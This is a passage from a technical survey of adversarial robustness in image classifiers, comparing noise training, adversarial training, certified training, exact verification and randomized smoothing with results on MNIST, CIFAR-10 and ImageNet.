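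Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a moderate benefit from training on much stronger noise. They start from a classifier with a flat boundary. If it misclassifies a share μ of the copies of a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error lies at a Euclidean distance of:

```
d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)
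```

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a share μ of a standard normal distribution lies, which is −2.33 for 1%. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, this puts the error at a distance of 0.23, as calculated earlier, while typical noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture lie at 5.54. The difference is large because the picture has many dimensions. With only three input numbers, typical copies would lie at 0.17, closer than the error.

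Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test picture, they found the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 after ordinary, Gaussian and PGD training, and ImageNet networks after ordinary and Gaussian training. Most pictures fell close to the predicted line. Adversarial examples are therefore about as near as the networks' mistakes on noisy pictures would suggest, and strangely shaped boundaries are not needed to explain them.

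The agreement is only approximate, and PGD may miss the nearest error. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

If the boundary stays flat and training doubles the noise a network can tolerate, the formula implies that the nearest error moves twice as far away. On average, noise training and adversarial training each increased both quantities, but noise training increased the tolerated noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error more. When Ford and colleagues attacked the networks with 100-step PGD, noise training improved robustness moderately over ordinary training, and adversarial training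 improved it further.

By the formula, full protection against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would require a network to keep a flat boundary 1.74 away from a picture. To do so, it could misclassify at most 1% of the picture's noisy copies at σ = 0.75, which is a lot of noise on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The networks that Ford and colleagues trained fall far short of this. One trained at σ = 0.25 classified 99.4% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 62.2% of noisy test pictures. Noise training thus has a generalisation gap much like the one Schmidt and colleagues described for adversarial robustness.

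For noisy pictures, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a similar result without assuming a flat boundary. If any classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. For the typical distance to an error to exceed 5 at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵. A defence that protects noisy pictures from attack must therefore also reduce errors under random noise, and on CIFAR-10 this reduction accounted for most of the gain from adversarial training around noisy pictures.

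### The same networks on corrupted pictures

Ford and colleagues also tested both kinds of training on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test pictures with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog at five strengths. For Gaussian training they drew σ between zero and a maximum for each picture. The figures are accuracies averaged over the five strengths:

| Training (CIFAR-10-C) | All corruptions | Shot noise | JPEG compression | Contrast |
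|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 77.2% | 92.2% |
| PGD | 80.9% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 77.0% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 41.5% |

The averages for PGD training and mild Gaussian training are almost equal, so this test does not reproduce the ranking under attack. Gaussian training did better on noise and PGD training on every kind of blur. Both lost accuracy on fog and changes in contrast. At the strongest contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% after ordinary training, 55.3% after PGD training and 19.4% after mild Gaussian training.

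On ImageNet-C, the same kind of test for ImageNet, Gaussian training raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%. The benefit depended on details a person would hardly notice. On images with the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% when the researchers added the noise directly, but 10% when they used the published files, which had been JPEG-compressed after the noise was added.

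On MNIST, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was more resistant to attack than an ordinary network but less resistant to noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, the PGD-trained network scored 78.2% and the ordinary network 96.9%. When random pixels turned black, the scores were 27.5% and 81.4%. The likely reason is the thresholding in the PGD-trained network's first layer, which does not keep the boundary far away in every direction, so the flat-boundary formula does not apply.

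### When an attack misses errors that exist

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it can fail on a vulnerable network if the gradient is useless. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 30 changes none of its predictions and leaves it exactly as easy to fool. But a margin of 5 becomes 150, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks in proportion to e⁻¹⁵⁰. Standard single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD stays at its starting point and the measured robust accuracy rises.

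Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can mislead an attack like this:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence includes a rounding step that has no slope.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices at test time, so each gradient describes a slightly different classifier.
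- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence adds a very deep computation, which makes the gradient too small or too large to use.

They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all presented without proof as resisting an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on these effects, and the researchers found ways around all three. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more published defences, whose designers had tried to test them with attacks adapted to each defence. Ford and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, among hundreds of papers on defences, they knew of only one, by Mądry and colleagues on PGD training, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed.

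Testing a defence on random noise takes little compute because it needs no gradient. Ford and colleagues tested several of the broken ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, on pictures with Gaussian noise, and none improved accuracy. Passing this test is only weak evidence of robustness, because training on noise improves accuracy on noisy pictures far more than it improves resistance to attack. Failing it doesn't prove that a network lacks robustness, since the robust MNIST network also fails.

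Researchers also look for results that a working attack should not produce, such as an attack with many gradient steps finding fewer errors than an attack with one. A list of five such warning signs became a common test for hidden gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can show none of these signs and still appear robust because its gradients are hidden. Their warning concerns defences that inject random noise into the network. Unlike training on noisy pictures, these defences keep the randomness during the attack.

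### What AutoAttack changed

The result of a PGD test depends on the number of steps, their size, the number of restarts and the loss, which the person running the test chooses. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that even details of the implementation can matter. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail:

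- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while raising the cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-T** aims the same search at particular wrong classes. Its loss is a ratio of score differences, so multiplying every score by 30 has no effect on it.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that pushes the picture across the boundary into a chosen class.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients.

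According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), this design is a response to a checklist that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Under the checklist, testers should use several different attacks, confirm that each has run for long enough, and adapt attacks to the defence. AutoAttack does the first two automatically but cannot adapt to the defence, because its settings are the same for every network.

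According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The choice of attack can change the result substantially even for a network that has learned some real robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a one-step method scored 51.3% after 50-step PGD and 42.4% after AutoAttack, both at ε = 8/255. This gap of about nine points is larger than the difference between many competing training methods, so comparing a PGD figure from one paper with an AutoAttack figure from another reveals little about which method is more robust.

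AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Talluri cites a later attack that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It handles losses where one term produces most of the gradient and steers the search in a poor direction. Other studies in the same survey found that TRADES can hide gradients at some training settings. Defences that clean a picture with an image generator before classifying it also failed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the generator's random choices.

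### Certified training under the same attacks

Attack results can rank certified and adversarial training, provided both face the same strong test. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, ran such a comparison. They trained networks with Wong and Kolter's bound, using 50 random projections, and with three methods based on intervals:

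- IBP
- Fast IBP, which trains in fewer epochs
- CROWN-IBP, which begins with a tighter relaxation and gradually shifts to plain intervals

Adversarial training used a ten-step attack. All the networks were then attacked with an expanded AutoAttack, which added restarts and aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.

Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Within each dataset, all the methods used essentially the same network. Converted from errors to accuracies, some of the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are:

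| Dataset and limit | Adversarial training | Wong and Kolter's bound | Fast IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.1 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.4 | 67.9% | 19.4% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, ε = 0.75 | 96.5% | 90.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 30.2% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 15.1% |

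De Bartolomeis and colleagues conclude that networks from certified training are usually less robust under attack. The gap was up to 15 points on CIFAR-10, in the ℓ2 comparison, and up to 20 on Tiny ImageNet, where they used limits of 1/255 (ℓ∞) and 5/255 (ℓ2). On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, Wong and Kolter's method was 4.9 points behind.

The certified networks also lost more standard accuracy, up to 25 points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST they lost at most about 2 points at the radii in the main comparison. Wong and Kolter's method was too computationally demanding for Tiny ImageNet, so the only certified training methods tested there were the interval methods.

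MNIST under ℓ∞ limits is the main exception. Fast IBP beat adversarial training there at every ε, and its lead grew from 0.4 points at ε = 0.1 to almost 22 at ε = 0.4. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a smaller exception. Fast IBP led by 2.3 points, but its standard accuracy was around 46%, compared with 76% for adversarial training.

The choice of certified method mattered as much as the choice between certified and adversarial training. The tight relaxation worked best under ℓ2 limits and at small ℓ∞ limits, while interval bounds worked best at large ℓ∞ limits. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 limit of 72/255, Fast IBP and CROWN-IBP scored 10%, no better than giving the same answer for every image.

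The CIFAR-10 networks were trained for different numbers of epochs: 150 for adversarial training, 60 for Wong and Kolter's method, 160 for Fast IBP and 2,000 for the other two interval methods. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, criticise the mixed schedules and call the adversarial training baseline weak. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network against a one-step attack (N-FGSM) and reached 37.8% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than both the 30.2% and the 32.5% in the table.

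A stronger baseline would remove the exception on CIFAR-10 and widen adversarial training's lead where it already has one. The MNIST exception has more support. Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 that IBP-trained networks withstood 200-step PGD better than PGD-trained networks at ε = 0.3 and 0.4, and certified training was also ahead at ε = 0.3 in a 2024 benchmark that De Palma and colleagues cite.

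### What makes the gap wider

De Bartolomeis and colleagues looked for the cause by varying one condition at a time, using Wong and Kolter's method as their example of certified training. Besides CIFAR-10, they used an artificial problem with ten input numbers, in which the points lie on two concentric spheres, one for each class. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to distinguish points on the inner sphere from points on the outer one.

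They first changed the shape of the perturbation set, letting the attacker move a point by up to ε along any one of k random, mutually perpendicular directions. A larger k makes it more likely that one direction points towards the other class, although ε stays the same. Searching along each line finds the worst change, so the results do not depend on the quality of an attack. As k grew, the gap in robust error reached 45 points on the spheres and 5 on CIFAR-10. The gap in standard error reached 25 points on the spheres and 15 on CIFAR-10.

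The second condition was ε. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison under ℓ2 limits, adversarial training's lead over Wong and Kolter's method grew with ε, from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 7.0 at 18/255, 14.9 at 36/255 and 24.4 at 72/255. This pattern does not hold for every method and limit, since on MNIST it was Fast IBP's lead that grew with ε.

In the third condition, the two spheres were closer together, and the gap in robust error rose to 35 points. The classes of a real image dataset cannot be moved closer together in this way.

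The researchers propose that unstable neurons, the only ones that Wong and Kolter's bound has to approximate, link these conditions. A larger ε or a smaller distance between classes requires a more intricate boundary, which a ReLU network builds from more flat pieces. More neurons then switch on or off close to the training points. This loosens the bound, so training penalises the network more for mistakes that no permitted perturbation causes.

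In their experiments, the number of unstable neurons during training did rise with k, ε and the closeness of the classes. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed. The explanation also fits Wong and Kolter's method better than the interval methods. Interval bounds are even looser for unstable neurons, yet the interval methods gave the best results on MNIST at large ε.

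### Certified training tuned to withstand attacks

Researchers normally choose the settings of certified training to maximise the number of proofs. De Palma and colleagues instead chose them to maximise accuracy under attack, to test whether a bound could help adversarial training. They had noticed that PGD training with more steps produced networks with smaller interval bounds, even though PGD training never computes those bounds.

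Their main method, Exp-IBP, multiplies two losses:

```
(loss on the attacked picture)^(1 − α)  ·  (interval bound on the loss)^α
```

At α = 0 this is adversarial training and at α = 1 it is IBP. The product remains usable when the bounds are very large. In an untrained 18-layer ResNet at ε = 24/255, the average interval bound on the loss was about 2 × 10¹⁶, which becomes roughly 2 when raised to the power 0.02. In a weighted sum, a bound this large either swamps the attack loss or needs a weight so small that the bound has little effect once it has fallen. De Palma and colleagues also tested such a sum, called MTL-IBP, and a penalty called ForwAbs, which takes less computation and limits the growth of the intervals with one extra pass through the network.

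All three methods prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training on CIFAR-10, at both 8/255 and 24/255. The researchers picked these runs by their results on the test images, so the experiment shows that prevention is possible but doesn't give a fair estimate of accuracy. In the later experiments, they chose the settings on held-out training images and used N-FGSM for the attack.

The clearest successes came from a seven-layer convolutional network that they trained for 160 epochs, raising ε gradually over the first half. The figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 after AutoAttack, averaged over five runs, with standard accuracy in brackets:

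| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% (77.3%) | 7.1% (62.4%) | 0.2% (57.5%) |
| Five-step PGD | 37.3% (79.8%) | 18.2% (64.1%) | 11.5% (49.3%) |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1% (77.1%) | 21.1% (58.4%) | 15.1% (40.0%) |
| ForwAbs | 37.9% (74.3%) | 17.6% (46.5%) | 14.4% (30.2%) |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% (76.3%) | 20.7% (31.3%) | 14.8% (23.0%) |
| IBP | 29.4% (39.4%) | 21.7% (31.7%) | 16.7% (23.5%) |

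Exp-IBP was more robust than five-step PGD training at all three limits. At the usual limit of 8/255, ten-step PGD was the most robust, and IBP was almost 11 points behind it. IBP was the most robust at 16/255, but its lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the averages. Its lead was clearer at 24/255, where a version of Exp-IBP with a five-step attack scored 16.5%, almost the same as IBP.

The networks that did best at 24/255 were poor classifiers. IBP classified less than a quarter of the unaltered pictures correctly, while guessing would get 10% right. Ten-step PGD training had 1.6 points less robust accuracy than IBP but 16.5 points more standard accuracy.

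Interval bounds proved the IBP network robust on 16.6% of the test pictures at 24/255, so a better attack could barely lower the 16.7% that survived AutoAttack. The bounds proved nothing about the network trained with ten-step PGD, and its figure of 15.1% might fall under a better attack.

The benefit depended on depth. With a shorter schedule of 30 epochs at 24/255, Exp-IBP scored 13.7% on the 18-layer ResNet, compared with 15.8% for ten-step PGD training, while both scored 15.3% on a five-layer network. Interval bounds grow with every layer, so keeping them small constrains a deep network more. In these runs, Exp-IBP took slightly less time per epoch than five-step PGD, which took a little over half as long as ten-step PGD. ForwAbs took hardly longer than N-FGSM alone.

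On CIFAR-100, the bounds did not help the seven-layer network. At a perturbation limit of 24/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.2% with ten-step PGD training, 4.3% with ForwAbs, 3.8% with IBP and 3.3% with Exp-IBP. The certified methods prevented collapse on the deeper ResNet, but they lowered average robustness at smaller limits, and the linearity penalty ELLE worked better throughout. On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse by itself, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255.

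Adversarial training also keeps its lead when ε is small. The new study also attacked networks that De Palma and a different group of co-authors had published earlier, which were trained with mixtures of attacks and interval bounds, using settings chosen for provable robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best of these networks scored 69.3% after AutoAttack, while one-step adversarial training of the same network design scored 74.5%. At 8/255, the accuracy of one-step training fell to zero, and the best published mixture scored 36.5%, about one point below N-FGSM. Training with a bound therefore helps most against attacks when ε is large and the network is shallow, or when a one-step attack would otherwise fail. Papers on certified training, such as the one by Melis and colleagues, now report accuracy after AutoAttack beside certified accuracy, which makes such comparisons easier.

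### Planted hard examples

Even a strong attack measures only a network's average robustness over the test pictures. Jung and Szyller plant difficult pictures in the training set to test a defence where it is weakest. They select 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures that an earlier network places near a class boundary, and relabel each with that network's second-ranked class. After robust training, they keep the planted pictures whose wrong label the new network has learned, and check whether 20-step PGD can restore the original label within ε = 8/255.

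PGD training and TRADES performed similarly against an ordinary attack but quite differently against the attack on planted pictures. For an 18-layer ResNet with PGD training, the ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly, and the attack on planted pictures succeeded 91.1% of the time. For TRADES, the figures were 38.7% and 64.3%.

The 91.1% is not an error rate for ordinary pictures, because a planted picture still shows an object of its original class and the attack pushes the network back towards an answer that the rest of its training supports. The result does show that some of a network's predictions can be far easier to change than its average robustness suggests. In the run with PGD training, the attack already overturned 61% of the planted labels at 4/255.

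Jung and Szyller ran the same audit on a network trained with CROWN-IBP. On average, its certificates covered changes of up to about 12/255 for regular pictures but only 2/255 for planted ones, and nearly 5% of the planted pictures had no certificate for any positive ε. The attack restored 31.7% of the original labels within 8/255, but every change that did so was larger than the picture's certificate covered.

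## Robustness measured by proof

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains three small networks on MNIST and measures their robustness by attack and by proof. The results below are for ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.1, and the proofs use interval bounds:

| Training (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | Standard accuracy | After PGD | Certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.94% | 29.17% | not computed |
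| On PGD images | 99.15% | 97.14% | 0% |
| On interval bounds | 94.85% | 92.21% | 90.33% |

PGD training does best of the three when robustness is measured by attack. Its network is about 5 points more accurate than the interval-trained network under the PGD attack and 4 points more accurate on unaltered images. Measured by proof, the ranking of these two reverses, with a proven accuracy of 90% for the interval-trained network and 0% for the PGD-trained one. Together, the attack and the proof place the interval-trained network's true robust accuracy within a two-point range, but the PGD-trained network's could be anywhere from 0 to 97.14%. Other attacks (FGSM, larger steps and random starts) left the PGD-trained network with between 97.1% and 97.4% accuracy, which makes a true figure near 97% more plausible but does not prove it.

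The comparison is not controlled. The interval-trained network shrinks the image in its first layer instead of its second, and it trained for 25 epochs, the first ten at a smaller ε, while the others trained for 10. According to the chapter, tuning would improve the interval-trained network quite a bit, and in experiments by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, Fast IBP reached 98.3% under attack at the same ε. None of the three networks uses Wong and Kolter's tighter dual bound.

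### Wong and Kolter's own results

Wong and Kolter tested their method on four datasets. Besides MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST, and a set of smartphone sensor recordings of human activity, which are not pictures at all. Converted from errors to accuracies, their results are:

| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard accuracy | After FGSM | After PGD | Certified |
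|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 98.93% | 49.99% | 18.32% | 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 98.20% | 96.07% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 90.64% | 22.02% | 18.15% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | Certified | 78.27% | 68.75% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| Activity, 0.05 | Ordinary | 95.05% | 39.43% | 36.18% | 18.44% |
| Activity, 0.05 | Certified | 92.20% | 78.51% | 78.48% | 78.10% |
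| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 83.99% | 37.79% | 16.57% | 0% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Certified | 79.62% | 66.72% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table: 65.48% after PGD and 57.91% certified.)

On every dataset, the accuracy that Wong and Kolter could prove for their network is far above the ordinary network's accuracy under PGD attack. A tighter proof or a stronger attack could only widen this difference. Their training lowered standard accuracy by anywhere from under 1 point on MNIST to 12 points on Fashion-MNIST. The gap between their network's accuracy under attack and its proven accuracy was only 0.4 points on the activity data, where the network had a single hidden layer, but about 7 points on SVHN.

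In all four cases, the table compares certified training with ordinary training. It shows that certified training is much better than no defence, which was also true of adversarial training by then, but it doesn't compare the two defences. Later results on SVHN give some reason not to assume that certified training is better. Rice, Wong and Kolter reached 61.0% accuracy after PGD with adversarial training at ε = 8/255, about three times the limit in Wong and Kolter's table, although they used a much larger network.

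The 2018 follow-up by Wong and colleagues raised the certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 to 96.33% with a larger network. It also gave the first results of this method on CIFAR-10. The best earlier certified accuracy there at 2/255 was 20%, by a different method. For single networks, the new figures were:

| Network (hidden units) | ε | Standard accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (6,244) | 2/255 | 61.09% | 47.25% |
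| Large (62,464) | 2/255 | 68.72% | 53.41% |
| ResNet (107,496) | 2/255 | 68.28% | 53.89% |
| Small (6,244) | 8/255 | 27.76% | 20.75% |
| Large (62,464) | 8/255 | 19.44% | 16.57% |
| ResNet (107,496) | 8/255 | 28.67% | 21.78% |

The cascades achieved the lower errors in the paper's abstract, such as 3.1% on MNIST, but the certificates do not strictly carry over to cascades.

At 8/255 the networks classify poorly even without an attack. The ResNet gets 29% of unaltered pictures right, while the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues got 87% right, and 46% after a 20-step attack. Having ten times as many hidden units made the large network's result worse. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the capacity lost because the bound penalizes the weights.

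A better proof at test time would hardly have raised the share of pictures certified for that ResNet. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on a network of the same design and training. The dual bound certified 21.48% of the test pictures for this network, and the true robust share was between 22.40% and 22.71%. The bound therefore missed about one picture in a hundred. Nearly all of the shortfall came from training on the bound, which produced a network that could recognise so few pictures.

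### Fragile, or hard to check?

The PGD-trained network in the tutorial has a certified accuracy of zero. This could mean that it has many adversarial examples that PGD failed to find, or that interval bounds are too loose to prove its robustness. An exact verifier can distinguish between these explanations, at least on small networks.

Tjeng and colleagues turn the question into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Every unstable ReLU gets a switch a. With ẑ for the unit's input, z for its output, and l and u for the limits on the input, the constraints are:

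```
z ≥ 0      z ≥ ẑ      z ≤ u·a      z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − a)      a = 0 or 1
```

Setting a = 0 forces the output to 0, and setting a = 1 forces it to equal the input, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe Wong and Kolter's triangle instead. The solver starts with this relaxed problem and tries fixing switches at 0 or 1 only where the relaxation is inconclusive.

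Tighter limits l and u can reduce the number of switches, because a unit that provably stays on or off doesn't need one. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits with fast interval arithmetic, and solve a linear program for a tighter limit only if the first limits don't prove that the unit stays on or off. They also rule out rival classes whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest.

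They had two networks of the same small design for MNIST, one trained by Wong and Kolter's method and one trained on PGD images:

| Training (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | Standard accuracy | After PGD | True robust accuracy | Unstable ReLUs (of 4,804) | Mean time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 121 | 3.5 s |
| On PGD images | 99.04% | 95.90% | 92.79% to 95.79% | 546 | 136 s |

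Wong and Kolter's table lacks this comparison. Under attack, the certified network and the PGD-trained network differ by one picture in 10,000. The exact verifier does not settle which is more robust. It found adversarial examples for 438 pictures with the certified network and 421 with the PGD-trained network, but for the PGD-trained network it ran out of time (20 minutes per picture) on another 300. If more than 17 of those 300 have adversarial examples, the certified network is more robust. Standard accuracy was almost a full percentage point higher with PGD training.

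The two networks differ much more in how easy they are to check. On the certified network, the solver usually did not need to try any switch settings, and nearly all of the 3.5 seconds went into computing the limits. The PGD-trained network had over four times as many unstable units, and the solver could rule out an average of only 3 of the 10 classes in advance, compared with 6 or 7 for the certified network.

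For another PGD-trained MNIST network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, the verifier determined whether every test image was robust. The network classified 90.97% of the images correctly under the PGD attack, and the best earlier relaxation certified 84.59% as robust. The exact figure was 90.26%, so the attack overestimated robustness by 0.7 percentage points and the relaxation underestimated it by 5.7. Wong, Rice and Kolter's later exact check of a PGD-trained MNIST network is consistent with this result. On MNIST at this ε, adversarial training therefore produces real robustness that proofs requiring less computation fail to detect.

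It would be rash to assume the same at larger ε, where attacks also miss more. Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact figures for four MNIST networks of the small design, each trained with Wong and Kolter's bound at the ε on which they tested it:

| ε | After PGD | True robust accuracy | Certified by the dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
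| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overstated robustness by almost 10 points. It tended to miss errors on images whose nearest adversarial example lay just inside the limit. AutoAttack, a stronger attack developed later, might have found some of them. The bound erred by more than PGD at every ε, even though training had minimised that bound.

No comparable exact result exists for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks discussed in the previous sections. Those networks are far larger, have many more unstable units, and are trained on a harder dataset. Their true robust accuracy lies below the AutoAttack figure by an unknown amount.

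### What the triangle costs

Wong and Kolter's bound loses precision through both the triangles and the quick approximate solution of the linear program. If most of the loss came from the approximate solution, a better solver would remove most of it. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* by solving the linear programs exactly, including the separate programs for the limits of every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

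They searched for the largest ε at which each picture is safe. A proof gives a lower limit on that ε, and a PGD attack gives an upper limit. On networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ordinary or robust training, the PGD limit was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the proven limit. Solving the linear programs exactly raised the proven limit only slightly. If PGD could not fool a network on a picture below ε = 0.1, the proof for that picture might therefore reach only somewhere between 0.02 and 0.07.

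Part of that gap could come from PGD, which may miss a closer adversarial example. But PGD cannot explain the gap in robust error that remained between exact solutions of the relaxation and the exact verifier's answers. Tjeng and colleagues had found a similar gap on small MNIST networks, where the best proven distance under an ℓ∞ limit was less than half the true distance, and the shortfall grew with network depth.

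Salman and colleagues also proved that several methods that looked different have the same limit, which they called a barrier. Some researchers had relaxed the network first and then taken the dual, while others had taken the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem. For ReLUs and most other common units, both approaches give the same best bound.

The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each ReLU separately and use only the single number going into it. That number is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the limits on those outputs contain more information than the limits on the sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) adds inequalities that use this extra information. The resulting relaxation still treats one neuron at a time, but the paper's fast version proved more than the best possible method subject to the barrier. The multi-neuron relaxations, semidefinite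 programs and branch-and-bound verifiers described earlier overcome the barrier in other ways.

Exact verification can also be made faster by changing the network rather than the verifier. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to have sparse (mostly zero) weights and stable ReLUs. Sparse weights alone made some previously intractable verification problems solvable, and stable ReLUs made verification a further 4 to 13 times faster. Both properties can be added to many kinds of training, including adversarial training, so a network can be verifiable without being trained to minimise a proven bound.

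Salman and colleagues remark that the approach reduces the network's performance somewhat, which seems hard to avoid. A ReLU that never switches within the ball acts as a linear unit there, so a network with few switching units has less freedom to bend its class boundaries between nearby images. Wong and Kolter's training also reduces the number of these unstable units, and its networks lose accuracy on hard datasets too. One benefit of certified training is that it produces a network a verifier can handle, but this matters little to someone who will never run a verifier.

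### A certificate from random noise

Noise training did little against attacks in experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues and by Ford and colleagues. But when combined with a change in how the network makes its predictions, noise training leads to a certificate of robustness under ℓ2 limits that works for networks of any size.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from a network f, called the base classifier. To classify a picture x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the class f predicts most often. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed this method as a provable defence and used it on ImageNet, but proved a looser guarantee.

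Suppose f names the class "cat" on a share p_A of all noisy copies, and the runner-up on a share p_B. Then g answers "cat" for every picture within a Euclidean distance R of x, where:

```
R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))        or, using only p_A:   R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)
```

Φ⁻¹ has the same meaning as before, and Φ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 99%, the second formula gives a radius of 1.16.

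The proof asks how far the cat share can fall when an attacker moves the picture by δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves along by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The attacker gains most if f has put all its non-cat answers where the shift adds the most weight, which is the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ. The worst possible base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the cat share after the shift is:

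```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )
```

In the example, a shift of length 0.5 lowers the share from 99% to no less than 91%, so "cat" still has the majority. The lower bound on the share falls to one half when the length of δ equals σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance to the nearest error, with an error rate of 1 − p_A. They had to assume a flat boundary, and they were describing the network itself. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about f, because a flat boundary is the worst case, but their guarantee applies only to the vote. It does not certify a noise-trained network that classifies each picture once, in the usual way.

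No larger radius can be certified from the shares p_A and p_B alone. For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius equals the true distance to the boundary, and smoothing does not change any prediction. For other networks, it can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g makes the same prediction at every distance from the input, but the certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

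Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Running f on 100 noisy copies of a picture gives a guess at the winning class, and running it on another 100,000 gives a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. A certificate can therefore be wrong with a probability of at most 0.1%, or on average at most ten false certificates over the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p_A is only 99.993%, which caps the radius at 3.8σ.

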